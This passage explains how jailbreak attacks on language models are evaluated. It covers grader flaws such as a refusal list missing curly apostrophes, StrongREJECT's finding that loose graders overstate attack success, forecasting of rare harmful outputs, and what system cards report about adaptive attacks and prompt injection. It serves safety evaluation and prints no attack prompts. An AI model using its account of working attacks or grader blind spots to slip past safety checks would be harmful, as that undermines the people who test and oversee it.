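Comparisons between models can be misleading even if the grader is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail 50% of the time and a grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. The reported failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the grader's mistakes are mostly false alarms for the first model and mostly missed failures for the second.

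In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 prompts to each of seven small open models, most from 2024, and graded the answers in two ways. A rule-based grader counted an attack as successful unless the answer contained a phrase from a list of refusals or was shorter than 50 characters. A second grader, the language model Phi-4, judged whether the answer gave any harmful content, even if incomplete.

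| Model | Success rate, rule-based grader | Success rate, language-model grader |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% |
| All seven models | 27.0% | 29.1% |

The large gap between the two Llama models came from a punctuation error. The list of refusals used straight apostrophes, so the rules missed refusals written with curly ones. At least 49 of Llama-3.1's 102 apparent successes were refusals of this kind, and removing them lowers its rate to 21.2%. The rules also counted many answers as successes when the model had misunderstood the prompt. The two graders' overall averages differ by only about two points, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem.

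The second grader, Phi-4, may also be inaccurate. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated it against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. Phi-4 was given only the first 500 characters of each answer, and it was also one of the seven models under test. The choice of threshold matters even more than these flaws, because Phi-4 rated 29.1% of answers at least partly harmful but only 2.6% fully harmful. The comparison is good evidence that the gap between the Llama models was spurious, but weak evidence of how often either model gives harmful answers.

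Loose grading inflated many earlier results. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had five people rate answers from several models and took the median rating as the correct score. Across 1,361 answers scored from 0 to 1, the average score from a grader that only searched for refusal phrases was 0.48 too high, the average from an earlier study's GPT-4 grader was 0.21 too high, and the average from OpenAI's moderation tool was 0.16 too low.

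The StrongREJECT paper's own grader scores a refusal as zero and otherwise averages ratings of how specific and how convincing the answer is. Its average error was 0.01. HarmBench, a dedicated classifier, did about as well on this measure.

The looser graders overestimated attack success because they counted any answer that was not a refusal. An earlier study had reported 43% success against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but Souly and colleagues found the full answers mostly vacuous or incoherent. They suspected that attacks which overcome refusals also make a model less competent. They tested this by applying 37 attacks to a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, and to GPT-4o on harmless exam questions. In both tests, the attacks best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

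These findings date from 2024, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also finds that the choice of grader can change a study's conclusions. StrongREJECT's scores again agreed well with human judgments, as did those of a newer grader that splits each request into smaller criteria. The paper recommends checking graders on more than one dataset and reporting the kinds of error they make as well as their accuracy.

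Some testers have a second grader check the first. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a panel of five models re-judged every apparently successful attack on three Claude models, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four of the five agreed. Rechecking removes many false alarms, although models with similar training may share mistakes. It cannot recover successes the first grader missed.

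Badly chosen requests make an estimate of robustness unreliable even if every response is graded correctly. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed counted a model as unsafe if it gave tips on using adult dating apps. The study also included ten requests about political activities, and they judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them.

### Forecasting rare failures

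A failure rate of one in 100,000 would produce about ten failures in a million uses, and the largest services handle billions of requests a day. A random test of 1,000 inputs has only a 1% chance of finding a failure at this rate. Showing directly that the rate is this low would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

A language model usually samples its answers, so a query that it refuses once may produce a harmful answer on the thousandth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the probability p that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one specific answer from the model's token probabilities. This gives more information about each query than a single answer does, because two queries that both led to refusals can have very different values of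 p.

The method then extrapolates from the riskiest queries. Each query receives a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. If one query in n has a score of at least ψ, then for large n the relation is approximately

log(1/n) = a · ψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. It assumes that the scores belong to a common family of distributions, whose upper tails follow the Gumbel distribution.

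The equation implies that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a p of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁶. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Shrinking it by another quarter gives a forecast of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about one in 32,000, for 10,000 queries. The forecast for 100,000 queries is about one in 2,400.

Many small risks can also add up. If each query is used once, the probability of at least one failure is

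1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 queries that each have a p of one in 100,000, this is 63%, although no single query is dangerous by itself.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest p for a particular harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250.

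The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates matter most because they would give a developer false confidence. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was more realistic because it counted any answer containing a key piece of information. Its forecasts were much more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

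These forecasts assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries and that users do not adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. The fit also uses only ten scores, and the test set may not reach far enough into the tail. The experiments used models from 2024 and extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, so forecasts for billions of queries remain untested. The method suits accidental failures and unskilled misuse better than determined attackers, who search for the worst input instead of drawing one at random.

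### What a report should state

A reader can interpret an attack success rate only if the report states the threat model, the number of attempts, whether the attacks adapted to the model, how accurate the grader was, and how well the model performed on ordinary tasks. Chouldechova and colleagues want grader accuracy reported separately for each model and type of attack, since an overall figure can hide errors like the one with Llama-3.1. A proven guarantee, such as a certified radius, needs no grader or attack budget but still needs a threat model.

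A report should also describe any changes to the test set. In its GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI said it had removed StrongREJECT examples on which all its models were consistently safe, because scores on the full set had become too high to distinguish between models. Removing them makes differences between models easier to see, but it also raises the failure rate, so the new scores can't be compared with scores on the full set. OpenAI also attributed some of one model's errors to the grader.

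Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers much of this list:

| Item | What the card provides |
|---|---|
| Threat model | separate prompt-injection results for coding, computer use and browsing; each section names the configuration tested |
| Attempts | success within one attempt and within 15 on Gray Swan's benchmark |
| Adaptivity | Gray Swan's benchmark, built from attacks in earlier competitions, and other internal and external tests of the safeguards |
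| Grader accuracy | no error rates in the executive summary |
| Ordinary performance | tests of harmless requests and general ability; a warning that the safeguards block some legitimate uses |

Fable and Mythos have the same weights but different safeguards, so a result for Mythos is better evidence about the underlying model, while a result for Fable better reflects what most users get.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found that most of the attacks that still succeeded against Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were adaptive, meaning they changed after each failure, while fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked. A test with only fixed attacks would have made these models look considerably safer. An Anthropic system card from June 2026 lists external red-teaming separately from tests against adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty,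 which pays outsiders for finding failures.

The September card also shows why a report should give separate results for each kind of attack. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.
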